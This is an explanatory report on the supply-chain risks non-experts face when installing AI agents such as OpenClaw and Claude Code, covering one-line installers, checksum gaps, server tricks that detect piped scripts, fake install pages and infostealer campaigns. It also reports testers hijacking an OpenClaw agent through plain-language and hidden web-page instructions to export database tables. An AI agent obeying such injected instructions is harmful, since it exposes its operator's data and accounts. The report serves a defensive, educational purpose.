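# Installing AI Agent Software Safely: Supply-Chain Risks and Safeguards for Non-Expert Users

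## What is being installed, and by whom?

An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands, reading files and using online accounts. If asked to tidy a folder, it moves the files itself instead of only giving advice, as a chatbot would. Programmers adopted these tools first. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), "normal people" began letting agents work on their desktops, calendars and files at the start of 2026. Such an agent usually runs on the person's own computer. The operator is the person who installs, configures and runs the agent, and can do so without knowing anything about security.

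The main examples are OpenClaw and Claude Code. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published OpenClaw in November 2025, under the name Warelay. It is free, its source code is public, and users give it instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It has no language model of its own, so it sends requests to one from OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, began as a programmer's tool for the terminal, a text window for typing commands. It now also comes as a desktop app. OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor do similar work.

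### What arrives with an installation

One install command brings in much more than one program. For Claude Code, the main program is a single ready-made file; OpenClaw also needs Node.js, a separate program that runs JavaScript code. The main program also needs dependencies, which are components written by other people, and these have dependencies of their own. Most dependencies come from a package registry, a public service for downloading programs and their components, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for the Python language.

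OpenClaw can also install a background service, the Gateway, which connects the chat apps to the model and the tools. OpenClaw's *Getting started* describes how the service registers itself with the operating system on Mac, Linux and Windows, so the agent can keep working after the operator closes the window.

Add-ons extend what the agent can do. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code. An MCP server is a program that connects the agent to outside tools or data through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Settings files record which model the agent uses, which tools it may run and, in OpenClaw's case, who may send it messages. Anthropic warns on Claude Code's setup page that deleting the configuration files erases the settings, the list of allowed tools, the MCP connections and the session history.

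The last part is the stored credentials. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists where they are kept: the WhatsApp login in a file inside a hidden folder, the model logins in a small database, the sessions for MCP servers in another, and the Slack tokens in the configuration or the system environment. The list helps people decide what to back up, but it would be just as useful to someone writing an infostealer, which is malware that collects passwords, login sessions and keys and sends them to an attacker.

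### Why a bad agent is worse than a bad calculator

Even a malicious calculator is a serious threat on an ordinary desktop computer, because it usually runs with the same permissions as the person who opened it and can read that person's documents. An agent differs in what it can access and in how normal its misbehaviour looks.

An attacker who controls a calculator app must still find the user's Slack login, because the app doesn't need it. An agent already has the login and uses it every day. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, trace this to OpenClaw's design, which connects a language model directly to the file system, the terminal, the browser and other applications, so that a sentence in plain language can lead the agent to run a command on the machine. An attacker may therefore not need to write malicious code, because text that misleads the model can be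 enough.

Misuse is also harder to detect in an agent than in a simpler program, because an agent that connects to a database at three in the morning may be doing its job, while a calculator that did so would stand out. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes a team of security testers who took control of an OpenClaw agent inside a private network and told it, in ordinary language, to query an internal database. The agent exported sensitive tables, and neither the firewall nor the intrusion detection system raised an alarm, since the agent had legitimate access to the network. The account doesn't include the testers' names or a detailed write-up, so it shows how such an attack works but gives little evidence of how often one succeeds.

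The operator is also unlikely to catch the problem by watching. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, including which commands to run. Each prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

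The usual technical answer is a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and networks that software can reach. This helps, but an agent is useful because of what it can reach. Zheng and colleagues point out that hidden instructions in a web page can still steer a sandboxed agent into misusing whatever the sandbox lets it access.

### Who the operators are

The makers of these tools want non-experts as users. Anthropic's setup page sends anyone new to the terminal to its *Terminal guide for new users*, which opens by saying that Claude Code works "even if you've never used a terminal before". The guide explains how to open the terminal, supplies one line to copy and paste, and later tells readers that they don't need to know how to code. It suggests that Windows users install a second program, Git, by clicking Next on every screen, and that they install it anyway if they're unsure whether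 they already have it. This is sensible advice for getting a beginner through setup, but it also gives beginners practice in accepting things they haven't read.

OpenAI has the same ambition for Codex. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the product, told Fortune (2026) that coding agents could reach "billions of users" if OpenAI can sandbox them properly and make them safe for non-technical people. OpenClaw advertises a working chat in about five minutes, but one of its maintainers, who goes by Shadow, warned on the chat service Discord in January 2026 that the software was far too dangerous for anyone who could not run a command line.

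Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of operators without security training. The nearest figures come from OpenAI. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than five million weekly Codex users, of whom about 20%, or roughly a million, were knowledge workers rather than developers. By the end of September, Codex and ChatGPT Work (OpenAI's work-oriented version of ChatGPT) together had more than 35 million weekly users, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), but that total doesn't separate programmers from other users.

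OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of non-developers using Codex rose 137-fold on personal accounts and 189-fold on organizational ones between August 2025 and early June 2026. These figures are hard to use because they don't show how many non-developers use Codex, and such large multiples usually start from a very small base.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the growth figures, separated developers from non-developers by what they asked for. An automated classifier labelled each request as software development, other work or personal use, and each user was assigned their most common label over 30 days. In a check on a small sample of employees, the labels matched job titles for more than 90% of both engineers and sales staff. But outside a company full of engineers, the method can go wrong in both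 directions. A florist who spends a month getting Codex to build a shop website counts as a developer, while a network engineer who uses it only for memos does not. Because the label reflects what people ask for, it is a poor guide to whether they could recognise a bad installer.

The same study suggests that most potential operators have not started using agents yet. Among people with personal accounts who used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% had used Codex. On organizational accounts, the share was 17.3%.

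Anthropic had a model guess Claude Code users' occupations from their sessions, which worked in about 70% of cases. Computing jobs formed the largest group, followed by business and finance, then arts, design and media. In sessions that produced code, people outside software reached a verified success 29% of the time, against 34% for people in software. The tool works nearly as well for people outside software, which is part of the difficulty, because they may notice a botched spreadsheet but can't tell from a successful project whether the installation behind it was clean.

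User numbers for OpenClaw are the least reliable, because people run it on their own machines without signing up to a central service. *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition--Affect--Conation Framework* (2026) surveyed 436 users, of whom 42.2% were students, 21.1% academics or researchers and 36.7% industry professionals. Respondents came from an online survey platform and AI-related communities, and 59.2% held a postgraduate degree, so the sample cannot be taken to represent users in general. Wang and colleagues cite more than 330,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the source code, but stars are bookmarks, and many people bookmark software they never install.

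### Three barriers

Zheng and colleagues name three obstacles between a non-technical operator and a safe setup, each of which matters only once the previous one is resolved. Some people do not know the risk because they cannot understand the vocabulary of security warnings. Others know something is wrong but do not know how to fix it, because the documentation gives them no clear action to take. Still others know what to do but lack the basic experience in running a computer system to do it.

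Zheng and colleagues' scheme draws on earlier research into why people fail at security. They cite a 1999 study by Whitten and Tygar as evidence that security interfaces built on experts' assumptions don't work for non-experts. They also cite a 2023 analysis by Pattnaik and others of 435,207 public posts by non-experts, who often asked for help with security and privacy and mostly struggled to solve such problems alone.

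The third barrier is the hardest to remove, as their own guide shows. Anyone can follow some of its advice, such as backing up files before a risky task. But the guide also advises readers to lock each dependency to a specific version and to configure the package manager (the program that fetches components from a registry) to refuse install scripts from untrusted sources. An install script is code in a package that runs automatically during installation. This advice is sound, but someone who has just opened a terminal for the first time is very unlikely to be able to follow it. Any safeguard can therefore be judged by which of the three barriers it removes.

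### From source code to the user's machine

A software supply chain is all the people, code, accounts and servers a program passes through before it runs on a user's machine. OpenClaw's developers write its source code, include dependencies and upload finished versions to npm. The operator finds a web page with an install command, the command downloads the program, and setup writes the settings. Add-ons and updates follow for as long as the agent stays installed. An attacker can compromise this chain at seven points.

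| Entry point | Its ordinary job | What an attacker does there |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency | Supplies code that the program needs | Plants malicious code that arrives inside genuine software |
| Publisher's credentials | Let the maintainers release new versions | Steals them and releases a version under the real name |
| Download server | Sends out the installer and the program | Breaks in and swaps the file |
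| Web page | Shows the install command | Copies the page and changes the command |
| Settings | Fix the agent's connections and permissions | Redirects a connection or loosens a limit |
| Add-on | Gives the agent a new ability | Publishes one with hidden instructions or code |
| Update | Replaces the installed version | Uses any of the other routes after the operator has stopped looking |

One attack can use several of these. In early 2026, somebody stole the npm publishing credentials of a maintainer of axios, a popular JavaScript component for web requests (unrelated to the news outlet). Zheng and colleagues recount that the thief released a malicious version whose install script fetched a remote-control program for the victim's Windows, Mac or Linux system. The attack reached computers where people were setting up OpenClaw, and it could have reached them even if they had gone to the right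 page and typed the right command.

The way OpenClaw is packaged increases this risk. Developers normally keep a lock file, which lists the exact version of every component. OpenClaw's developers keep and review one for its source code, but the package that users download does not include it, so the user's computer selects the component versions at install time. Two people who install the same version of OpenClaw a week apart can therefore get different component versions, some of which the developers may never have reviewed.

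Settings can also put users at risk, as an early flaw in OpenClaw shows. Versions before 2026.1.29 accepted a Gateway address from a web link, connected to it without asking, and sent it the token that proves the user's identity. According to Zheng and colleagues, one click on a malicious link could give an attacker full control of the agent and, through it, the ability to run code on the user's machine.

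Updates can introduce risks, but they also deliver fixes for flaws like that one. Claude Code's standard installation checks for new versions at startup and while running, downloads them in the background, and switches to them at the next start. By default, it gets each release as soon as it comes out. The operator decides once, at installation, to trust Anthropic's release process, and that decision covers every later version.

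### When a step disappears

Agent makers have worked hard to shorten setup. As of late November 2026, a new OpenClaw user can type `npx openclaw@latest`, see a one-line pointer to the security guide, and choose "Quick start". If the computer already has a working login for Claude Code or Codex, or a suitable key, that is the only prompt during setup itself. OpenClaw finds the login or key, tests it with a real request, saves the configuration and opens a control page, then asks whether to keep running in the background. OpenClaw's *Onboarding overview* lists the order in which a new Mac installation tries the access it finds: OpenClaw's own saved logins, then Codex, then Claude, then keys stored in the system environment, then models on the computer.

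Some manual setup steps are not worth keeping. A beginner who has to copy a secret key by hand may well paste it into a chat, which Zheng and colleagues tell people never to do. But copying the key also required the operator to decide that the program should have access to that account. Automatic detection can remove this decision along with the copying, though it doesn't have to. When Claude Code finds an Anthropic key in the system environment, it asks for approval before using it.

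The central difficulty in installing agents safely is that removing a step from the installation may also remove a check, and the people who benefit most from a shorter installation are the least likely to notice. If the program is malicious, it puts the operator's files and accounts at risk, and the operator has to pay for its use of the model.

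## What happens when a user pastes a one-line install command?

Many agent makers have reduced installation to a one-line installer, a command that downloads a script and runs it at once. A script is a text file of commands that the computer carries out in order. In January 2026, OpenClaw's command was:

```
curl -fsSL https://openclaw.ai/install.sh | bash
```

Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Installer* gives an almost identical line for Hermes, another AI agent.

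### The command, word by word

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| `curl` | Downloads whatever is at a web address |
| `-f` | Outputs nothing if the server reports an error, which keeps error pages away from bash |
| `-s` | Hides the progress display and any error messages |
| `-S` | Brings the error messages back |
| `-L` | Follows redirects if the server points to another address |
| `https://openclaw.ai/install.sh` | Gives the address of the script |
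| The vertical bar, or pipe | Passes the output of the program on its left to the program on its right |
| `bash` | Runs the text it receives as commands |

Bash is a shell, a program that runs the commands people type in a terminal. It runs commands from the pipe the same way, so the script has the user's own permissions. Bash runs the text as it arrives and doesn't save a copy, so there is usually no install.sh to examine if something goes wrong later.

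A user who checks the address carefully can still be misled if the command includes the `-L` option. *The curl* (2026), a blog post about installers of this kind, describes how an attacker can exploit an open redirect, a page on some websites that forwards visitors to whatever address the link contains. The attacker can write a command whose address starts with the genuine domain but which downloads a script from somewhere else.

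By May 2026, OpenClaw's *Installer internals*, the official documentation for the script, gave a command with two more options. `--proto '=https'` makes curl refuse unencrypted connections, and `--tlsv1.2` makes it refuse outdated encryption. Neither prevents a redirect to another domain that also uses HTTPS.

On Windows the equivalent is:

```
iwr -useb https://openclaw.ai/install.ps1 | iex
```

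`iwr` is short for Invoke-WebRequest, which downloads the script, and `-useb` selects a simpler way of reading the response. `iex` is short for Invoke-Expression, which runs text as commands in PowerShell, the Windows shell, so the user hands over the same control as with the earlier command.

### What OpenClaw's script does

The walk-through *OpenClaw* examined the install script as it stood in January 2026. The script had 1,416 lines, about 350 of which were colour codes, jokes and help text.

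The script first checked for Node.js, which OpenClaw needs. If a Mac had no Homebrew, a popular package manager, the script installed it and used it to get Node.js. On Linux, the script added NodeSource, an outside supplier of Node.js, to the system's list of package sources. It also installed Git, a tool for managing source code, if the computer lacked it. Then it installed the `openclaw` package from npm.

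On Linux, the system-wide steps used `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, usually after the user types a password. The script could also add lines to `.bashrc` and `.zshrc`, which hold commands that the shell runs whenever a terminal opens. These lines let the shell find OpenClaw.

The walk-through calls most of this "pretty standard stuff", which is fair for a programmer's tool, but it may surprise someone who thought they were installing a chat assistant. OpenClaw's edits to the start-up files are harmless, but a hostile script can use the same files to run its own command every time the user opens a terminal. Uninstalling OpenClaw leaves Homebrew, Node.js, Git and the NodeSource entry in place, and the user has to delete the start-up lines by hand.

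By late November 2026, the script that OpenClaw served from the same address had grown to about 178,000 characters. According to the May documentation, the script installed Homebrew on any Mac that lacked it, but the November version does so only if it needs Homebrew to get Node.js or Git. If it has to install Node.js on Linux, it first tries to install compilers and other build tools. It prints an "Install plan" that lists the operating system, installation method and requested version but doesn't mention Homebrew, Git or administrator rights. It then continues without asking for approval.

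Some careful users set npm to delay installing newly published versions, so that other people have time to discover a bad release. The current script sets that delay to zero when it installs OpenClaw and its dependencies, and it also switches off npm's report of known vulnerabilities. Overriding the delay is understandable, since a user who asks for the latest version might otherwise get an older one or an error, but the script does it without prompting the user. The script is stricter about npm install scripts, and on recent versions of npm it approves only the one in the OpenClaw package.

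After a fresh installation, the script starts OpenClaw's setup immediately if it can reach the user's terminal. If it finds an existing, configured copy, as it may when the user pastes the same line again, it instead upgrades OpenClaw, runs a repair program, tries to update the plugins and restarts the Gateway if it is running.

OpenClaw also publishes a less intrusive installer, `install-cli.sh`. According to the November version of OpenClaw's *Installer internals*, it needs no administrator rights and puts both Node.js and OpenClaw in one folder inside the user's home folder. This seems a better default for beginners, but they would have to know that it exists and why it might be preferable. The main installer offers a dry run, which prints the plan without making changes. This helps users check what the genuine script would do, but a malicious script could print a reassuring plan and then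 do something else.

### One act of trust becomes several

The installer can download and run other installers. On a Mac without Homebrew, OpenClaw's script may download Homebrew's setup script from GitHub and run it. On many Linux systems without a suitable version of Node.js, it downloads NodeSource's setup script and runs it with administrator rights.

Before running either one, the install script checks that the file is not empty and begins with `#!`, the usual opening of a script. A code comment calls this "a response-shape check, not an authenticity or completeness check". It can catch an error page sent in place of a script, but a malicious script would pass. The install script also refuses redirects for these downloads, which prevents one way of downloading from the wrong server.

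The user decided to trust openclaw.ai, but on a fresh computer the installation may also depend on Homebrew or NodeSource, GitHub, npm and the developers of all the dependencies. If NodeSource is used, it remains on the system's list of package sources after the installation and can supply later updates. The user sees little of this because, in its normal mode, the script sends the output of many steps to a temporary log, shows the end of the log only if a step fails, and deletes it afterwards.

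OpenClaw's script checks some other downloads against a checksum, a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. How the script responds to a failed check matters as much as the check. If the checksum for gum, a small program that decorates the terminal display, is wrong or unavailable, the script safely continues without gum. (It downloads gum only when someone runs the installer directly in a terminal, not through the piped command.) If the checksum for Bun, an optional replacement for Node.js, doesn't match, the script stops the installation, since OpenClaw couldn't run without Bun.

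The one-line installer for NVIDIA's OpenShell, which creates sandboxes for AI agents, was supposed to compare the download with a list of checksums. If it couldn't download the list, or the computer had no tool for computing checksums, it skipped the comparison and installed the program anyway. A missing tool is usually an accident, but an attacker who can alter the program may also be able to block the list, and the installer would then install the altered program without checking it.

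| Download | Check before use | If the check fails or cannot run |
|---|---|---|
| Homebrew and NodeSource setup scripts | File has content and begins with `#!` | Installation stops |
| Gum | Checksum | Installation continues without gum |
| Bun | Checksums of the archive and the program | Installation stops |
| OpenShell, in the earlier installer | Checksum | With no list or no tool, installation continued unchecked |

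A proposed change, *fix(install): make checksum verification mandatory*, would stop the OpenShell installation in both cases, while still letting users turn the check off. It was proposed for a separate copy of the project, so it doesn't show that NVIDIA fixed its own installer. However, NVIDIA has changed its installation method. Its *Installation* document describes a script that installs OpenShell through the computer's own package manager.

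Package managers commonly check signatures on packages they fetch from a repository, but when a script downloads a package file separately, some package managers install it without checking who signed it. It is unclear whether the current OpenShell installer stops when it can't verify a download.

### What HTTPS guarantees

The `https` in the address gives two protections. It encrypts the connection, so someone on the same café Wi-Fi can't read or change the script on its way. It also makes the server prove that it controls the domain, using a certificate from an organisation called a certificate authority. Atomic Object's *The Security Spectrum of curl* calls piping a script over plain HTTP "by far the most irresponsible" version of the practice, because the user has neither protection.

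HTTPS doesn't check whether the file on the server is harmless. If an attacker breaks into the server and replaces the script, HTTPS delivers the replacement intact. *Making curl|bash suck a tiny bit less* (jdarcy, 2016) distinguishes attacks on the connection from attacks on the server.

HTTPS also can't confirm that the user has the right domain, which can be hard to judge. On 12 January 2026, when OpenClaw was called Clawdbot, its *Installer internals* (2026) sent users to clawd.bot. By the end of the month, the page said the scripts came from openclaw.ai, but two of its links still used openclaw.bot. A careful user could therefore have found three plausible domains that month. An attacker can register another plausible one, get a valid certificate for it, and serve a cloned install page over HTTPS.

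The certificate system can fail too. OpenClaw's current script warns that some versions of Node.js may trust certificates signed with keys compromised in the October 2026 incident involving eMudhra, a certificate authority. Whoever holds such a key may be able to impersonate websites to any program that still trusts it. The script recommends a newer Node.js but continues with the old one. A beginner could easily miss this warning among the other output, or not know how to act on it.

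### Interrupted downloads

Bash can start running a piped script before curl has finished downloading it. If the connection drops, bash may run only the first part of the script, and the last command it runs may be incomplete. For example, `rm -rf ~/openclaw-temp` deletes a temporary folder, but if the download stops just after `~/`, bash receives `rm -rf ~/`, a command to delete the user's entire home folder.

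Script writers can prevent this by putting all the work inside a wrapper function, usually called `main`, and calling it at the end of the script. A function is a named group of commands that does nothing until another line calls it by name. If the download stops early, bash has read all or part of the function but not the line that calls it.

OpenClaw's current script follows this pattern. A few harmless lines run early, including one that picks a joke for the banner, but the call to `main` is in a short block at the bottom, which Bash runs only after reading the block's closing word. An interrupted download is therefore a real weakness of one-line installs in general but a minor one for OpenClaw, and users don't have to do anything to get this protection. OpenClaw's installer also saves the whole Homebrew or NodeSource script to a file before running it, so curl can report a broken transfer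 first.

### Scripts that change

The file at a web address can change, so a review of an install script applies only to the copy the reviewer read. The January walk-through accurately described a script that OpenClaw has since replaced, and a user who read it in November would not have learned about the waiting period. OpenClaw and NVIDIA's OpenShell both let users request a particular version of the program, but their standard install commands still fetch the latest installer.

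*The curl* recounts the 2021 attack on Codecov, whose customers regularly downloaded and ran its Bash Uploader script as part of their software testing. An attacker obtained a credential for Codecov's storage and added one line to the script that sent out secrets from the customers' systems. The attacker restored the clean version during audits. The attack went on for months, until a customer found that the checksum of the script Codecov was serving didn't match the published one. Almost none of Codecov's customers noticed, though most employed programmers, so it would be unreasonable to expect a home user to do better.

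### Servers that send different scripts

A server can also give two people different scripts at the same moment. It can easily do this by checking the name the requesting program gives, since curl and browsers normally identify themselves. Someone who opens the address in a browser may then see a harmless script, while someone who pastes the command gets a malicious one.

A subtler method lets a server distinguish a user who is saving the file with curl from one who is piping it into a shell. *The curl* credits the security blog idontplaydarts with demonstrating it in 2016. The script starts with a command that makes bash pause for a few seconds, followed by a lot of padding. While bash is paused, it reads nothing, so the pipe fills up and curl stops accepting data. The server treats this stall as a sign that a shell is running the script and sends a malicious ending. If the data flows steadily,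 the user is probably saving the file to read it, so the server sends a harmless ending.

The wrapper function doesn't help here, because the attacker writes the whole script. The remedy is to save the file, inspect it, and run that same saved copy, which works for people who can read shell code. For anyone else, the smaller benefit is that an expert can examine the saved file later.

### Why a Mac may not check the download

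When a Mac user downloads an app with a browser, the browser usually attaches a quarantine label to the file. When the user first opens the app, the label prompts Gatekeeper, part of macOS, to check for a signature from a registered developer and for notarization, which means Apple has scanned the app for known malware. Gatekeeper may then show a warning or refuse to open the app.

Curl ordinarily doesn't attach the label that triggers the usual Gatekeeper check, so a program it downloads may run without that check. A piped script may never be saved to disk. XProtect, Apple's separate malware scanner, can still block malware it recognises, but the user loses a prompt designed for people who can't judge software themselves.

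Anthropic signs the Mac version of Claude Code and has Apple notarize it, but a user who installs it with curl may still have to check the signature by running a terminal command that Anthropic provides. A browser download would have triggered a check automatically.

### Is piping to a shell unsafe?

Security specialists have criticised pasting one-line install commands for years. *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (Monperrus, 2026) calls the practice an "anti-pattern", a common solution that people should avoid. But it has serious defenders, and they are partly right.

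Varda (2015) wrote *Is curl|bash insecure?* in response to people who had dismissed Sandstorm, a system for running web apps in sandboxes, because its website offered a one-line installer. Varda mainly argues that any program installed in the traditional way gets the full authority of the user who runs it, so a malicious publisher can put harmful code in the program as easily as in the installer. Most package managers also run scripts from the packages they install, often with administrator rights. Piping a script from the web into a shell only makes this level of trust more visible. For programs that users don't want to trust this much, Varda recommends a separate machine, a virtual machine or perhaps a separate user account, but admits that this is more work than many people want.

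Varda also argues that users who accept other software that relies on HTTPS to prevent tampering have no good reason to treat a script from an HTTPS address as uniquely dangerous. In 2015 the websites of Firefox, Chrome and the Rust programming language all offered downloads that relied on HTTPS, and npm relied on it too.

*curl to sh* extends the defence to servers that send curl a different file. It argues that a user who runs the vendor's software already trusts the vendor, so a vendor who wanted to cause harm would not need to send a different file. This argument works for a dishonest vendor but is much weaker when someone has broken into an honest vendor's server, because the intruder needs to keep the vendor's staff and outside reviewers from noticing. The Codecov attacker made an effort to avoid detection, and selective delivery would have made that easier.

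In pastejacking, a web page places a different command on the clipboard from the one shown on the screen. *curl to sh* reports finding no real attack of this kind on installers and argues that the terminal should handle the problem, as zsh does by default and newer versions of bash seem to. *The curl* replies that criminals have long used the same trick to swap cryptocurrency addresses. If the terminal waits for the Enter key before running a pasted command, the user can read it first, but this only helps someone who would recognise a bad command.

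Piping a script into the shell adds fairly little risk compared with downloading an installer from the same website and running it unread. Interrupted downloads become a problem, but a wrapper function solves it. The timing trick also becomes possible, but only if the server is malicious or compromised. Piping also leaves less evidence behind. On a Mac, it may bypass Gatekeeper, which is probably the largest of these differences for non-experts.

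One-line install commands are harder to defend when the alternative is a signed package. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a particular file. Anthropic publishes Claude Code in signed repositories for apt, dnf and apk, three Linux package managers that check the signature automatically. If an intruder replaces the package on the server but doesn't have the secret key, the package manager should reject it. Someone who uses Anthropic's one-line installer on Linux has to do an equivalent check by hand, because the Linux program has no signature of its own.

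Signed packages have drawbacks too. The user must first download Anthropic's public key with curl and compare its 40-character fingerprint with the one in the documentation. Anyone who skips the comparison is relying on HTTPS for that first step, as users of the one-line command do. Signing helps more after that, because the package manager checks every later version against the same key. But package users normally have to start each upgrade themselves, while the one-line version updates in the background, and a beginner who forgets will miss security fixes.

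Varda accepted the case for signatures and, in the same post, announced a way to verify Sandstorm's installer with its developers' keys and a new version of the updater that checked signatures automatically. Varda also warned that users gain nothing from a key fetched from the server they are trying to check. The automatic updater helps non-experts more than manual verification does, because it protects people who have never heard of a signing key.

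The defence of piping a script into the shell is reasonable when the alternative is an ordinary download, but it doesn't show that one-line installers are as safe as signed packages. It also assumes the user has reached the right domain. An experienced programmer can often confirm this by checking the project's source code page or asking a colleague. A beginner who copied the command from a search result may have no independent way to check, and a command from a fake page will run just as smoothly.

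## How are users led to fake installers?

Fake installers work only if someone runs them, so attackers put them where people look for software: in search results, on code-hosting sites and, since late 2025, on the AI companies' own websites.

### ClickFix and InstallFix

In a ClickFix attack, a web page shows a fake problem, such as a failed download or a test to prove the visitor is human, and offers a command as the solution. The visitor pastes the command into a terminal and installs malware, so the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. HC3's *ClickFix Attacks* (2024), an alert from the US health department, traces the method to early 2024.

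Push Security's *InstallFix*, published in March 2026, describes attackers who copy a real tool's installation page and change the install command. The technique takes its name from the report. Visitors already want to install something and expect to paste a command, so the attacker doesn't need to invent a problem for them to fix. The invented problem is the weak part of other ClickFix attacks, because a website has no good reason to make people open a terminal to prove they are human. Push Security treats InstallFix as a branch of ClickFix, and many researchers call both ClickFix.

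### The Claude Code campaign

In the campaign that Push Security described, attackers bought Google ads for searches such as "Claude Code install", so their sponsored result appeared above Anthropic's own page. The address in the ad looked plausible, and search engines often shorten the addresses they display, which makes a fake address harder to spot.

The ad opened a near-perfect copy of Anthropic's installation page, with the same logo, layout and sidebar. Many of the copies were hosted on Cloudflare Pages, Squarespace and Tencent EdgeOne, which a company can't easily block because legitimate businesses use them too. The copies differed from the original mainly in the install commands, which fetched a script from the attackers' server instead of claude.ai.

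On Windows, the altered command made a built-in program download and run the attackers' code. The malware therefore ran inside trusted Microsoft software, as Malwarebytes' *Fake Claude Code install pages hit Windows and Mac users with infostealers* (2026) explains. The Mac command hid the address of the attackers' server in a string of scrambled-looking characters. Nothing alarming appeared on the screen in either case.

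Push Security identified the malware as Amatera, an infostealer that criminals can rent by subscription. The data it steals includes session cookies, which keep a user logged in to a website. A thief who copies one can often enter the account without the password, so the victim may have to end every open session as well as change the passwords.

On some of the copied pages, any other click led to the real Anthropic site. A victim could run the malicious command, follow a link and keep reading genuine documentation. Someone who thought the first attempt had failed could then install the real Claude Code, and because it worked, they would have little reason to suspect the earlier command.

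The method spread quickly. *InstallFix* (Walton, 2026), an analysis for the security company Expel, found 46 web pages that had served malicious copies of Anthropic's instructions within a month. The method accounted for 13% of the malware incidents Expel saw in March 2026. This is one of the few figures based on incidents rather than visits or web pages, but it covers only computers that Expel monitors and may not hold for home users.

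Push Security, which sells browser protection, reports that four in five of the ClickFix lures it intercepts reach people through search engines. The company sees only lures that load in a browser, and email filters may already have removed many of those sent by email, so search engines' share of all ClickFix attacks could be lower. Still, most of the campaigns against people installing AI agents have used search ads.

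### Malicious pages on genuine websites

Attackers can publish malicious instructions on a real company's website instead of registering a look-alike domain. In December 2025, Sophos found search ads that led to shared conversations on the real ChatGPT site, where attackers had disguised their instructions as a guide to cleaning up a Mac.

Attackers have also used Claude's website, claude.ai, where users can publish documents and small apps, called artifacts, as public pages. In February 2026, they published artifacts with fake instructions for installing Homebrew and bought Google ads for searches such as "brew macos". The ads showed the pages' real domain, claude.ai.

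AdGuard's *Claude-linked Google ads dupe macOS users into installing malware* reports about 25,000 clicks on two such pages, according to the pages' counters. Push Security reports more than 15,000 views for what appears to be the same campaign. The two companies may have read the counters at different times or included different pages. Neither figure counts how many visitors ran the command.

Claude labeled the pages as user-made, but in small print at the top, and the label didn't appear on phones. AdGuard, which sells ad blockers, reported one page as soon as it found it, but the page stayed up for another 16 hours. Within days, attackers had repeated the trick on Evernote, the note-taking service.

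Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* follows a longer campaign from 8 April to 14 June 2026, during which the attackers moved from look-alike sites to claude.ai. At first they used free web pages from the code-hosting service GitLab, with names that imitated Claude, Codex, Cursor and other tools. They changed the names constantly, and Trend Micro counted 106 malicious hostnames in all.

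From 6 May, the ads led to shared chats on claude.ai. An attacker can create one by chatting with Claude and pressing "Share", which generates a public link. The chats had titles such as "Apple Support" and gave step-by-step directions for opening the terminal and pasting a command. By the final wave, all the activity Trend Micro observed was on claude.ai.

The command installed MacSync, another infostealer. It first checked for a Russian keyboard setting and stopped if it found one, probably to spare computers in Russia and neighbouring countries. Otherwise it took browser passwords, cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys, which programmers use to log in to servers. According to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Abuse Google Ads and Claude.ai Chat Feature to Trick macOS Users* (2026), a warning from Thailand's cybersecurity response team, MacSync also took data from the Keychain, where a Mac stores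 passwords.

Trend Micro reports more than 2,000 victims, 30.5% of them in Taiwan. However, its totals for the six waves add up to 2,530 "traffic hits", so it seems to have counted visits to the pages. The number of infected computers is probably smaller.

### Fake repositories and look-alike packages

Some attackers reached users without buying ads. Between 2 and 10 February 2026, a GitHub account named "openclaw-installer" hosted a fake OpenClaw installer in a repository (a project's public folder of code). *Malware, from the Outside!*, by the security company Huntress, traces one infection to a user who searched Bing for "OpenClaw Windows". Bing's AI-generated answer recommended the fake repository as its top suggestion. Huntress concluded that hosting the malware on GitHub had been enough to get it recommended.

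The repository would have passed a quick inspection. Most of its visible code was legitimate, copied from a project by the internet company Cloudflare, but it was unrelated to the program visitors downloaded. On GitHub, a project's owner can upload a finished program separately from the code, and nothing guarantees that the two match, so even someone who could read the code would have learned little about the download.

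On Windows, the fake installer ran several infostealers and GhostSocks, a program that lets attackers send their internet traffic through the victim's computer. When an attacker then logs in to the victim's bank or email account, the login appears to come from the victim's usual connection, so fraud checks may not flag it. On a Mac, following the instructions installed Atomic macOS Stealer, which asked for the administrator password and gathered documents from the desktop and other folders.

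In May, Netskope's *OpenClaw's Hologram* (2026) reported a second wave of fake OpenClaw installers, which searched for more than 250 browser extensions that hold cryptocurrency or passwords.

Attackers also put malicious packages on npm under names that resemble Claude Code's official package, as Push Security notes. These catch people who mistype the name or copy it from an unreliable guide. (Language models sometimes invent package names, which gives attackers another set of names to register.)

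The largest batch of lures appeared at the end of November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware Lures* (2026), the security company JFrog found 3,501 pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and demos, linked to 1,559 GitHub repositories. In the newest wave, the attackers created a repository roughly every 30 seconds for about 11 hours.

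The lures offered game cheats rather than AI agents, and JFrog has no count of victims. The lures matter for agent users because the attackers faked signs of safety that beginners commonly rely on. The attackers' accounts gave one another's repositories about 340,000 GitHub stars, around 200 per repository. One download page showed a clean antivirus result, although no scan had been run. It also showed a correct checksum, which confirmed only that visitors had received the file the attackers intended.

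### Why "check the domain" fails

Checking the domain works against a crude copy at a strange address, but it doesn't work when an attacker publishes text on claude.ai, because the address and certificate are genuine. Visitors would have to know which parts of the site Anthropic writes and which parts any user can fill, and for artifacts the only clue was a line of small print.

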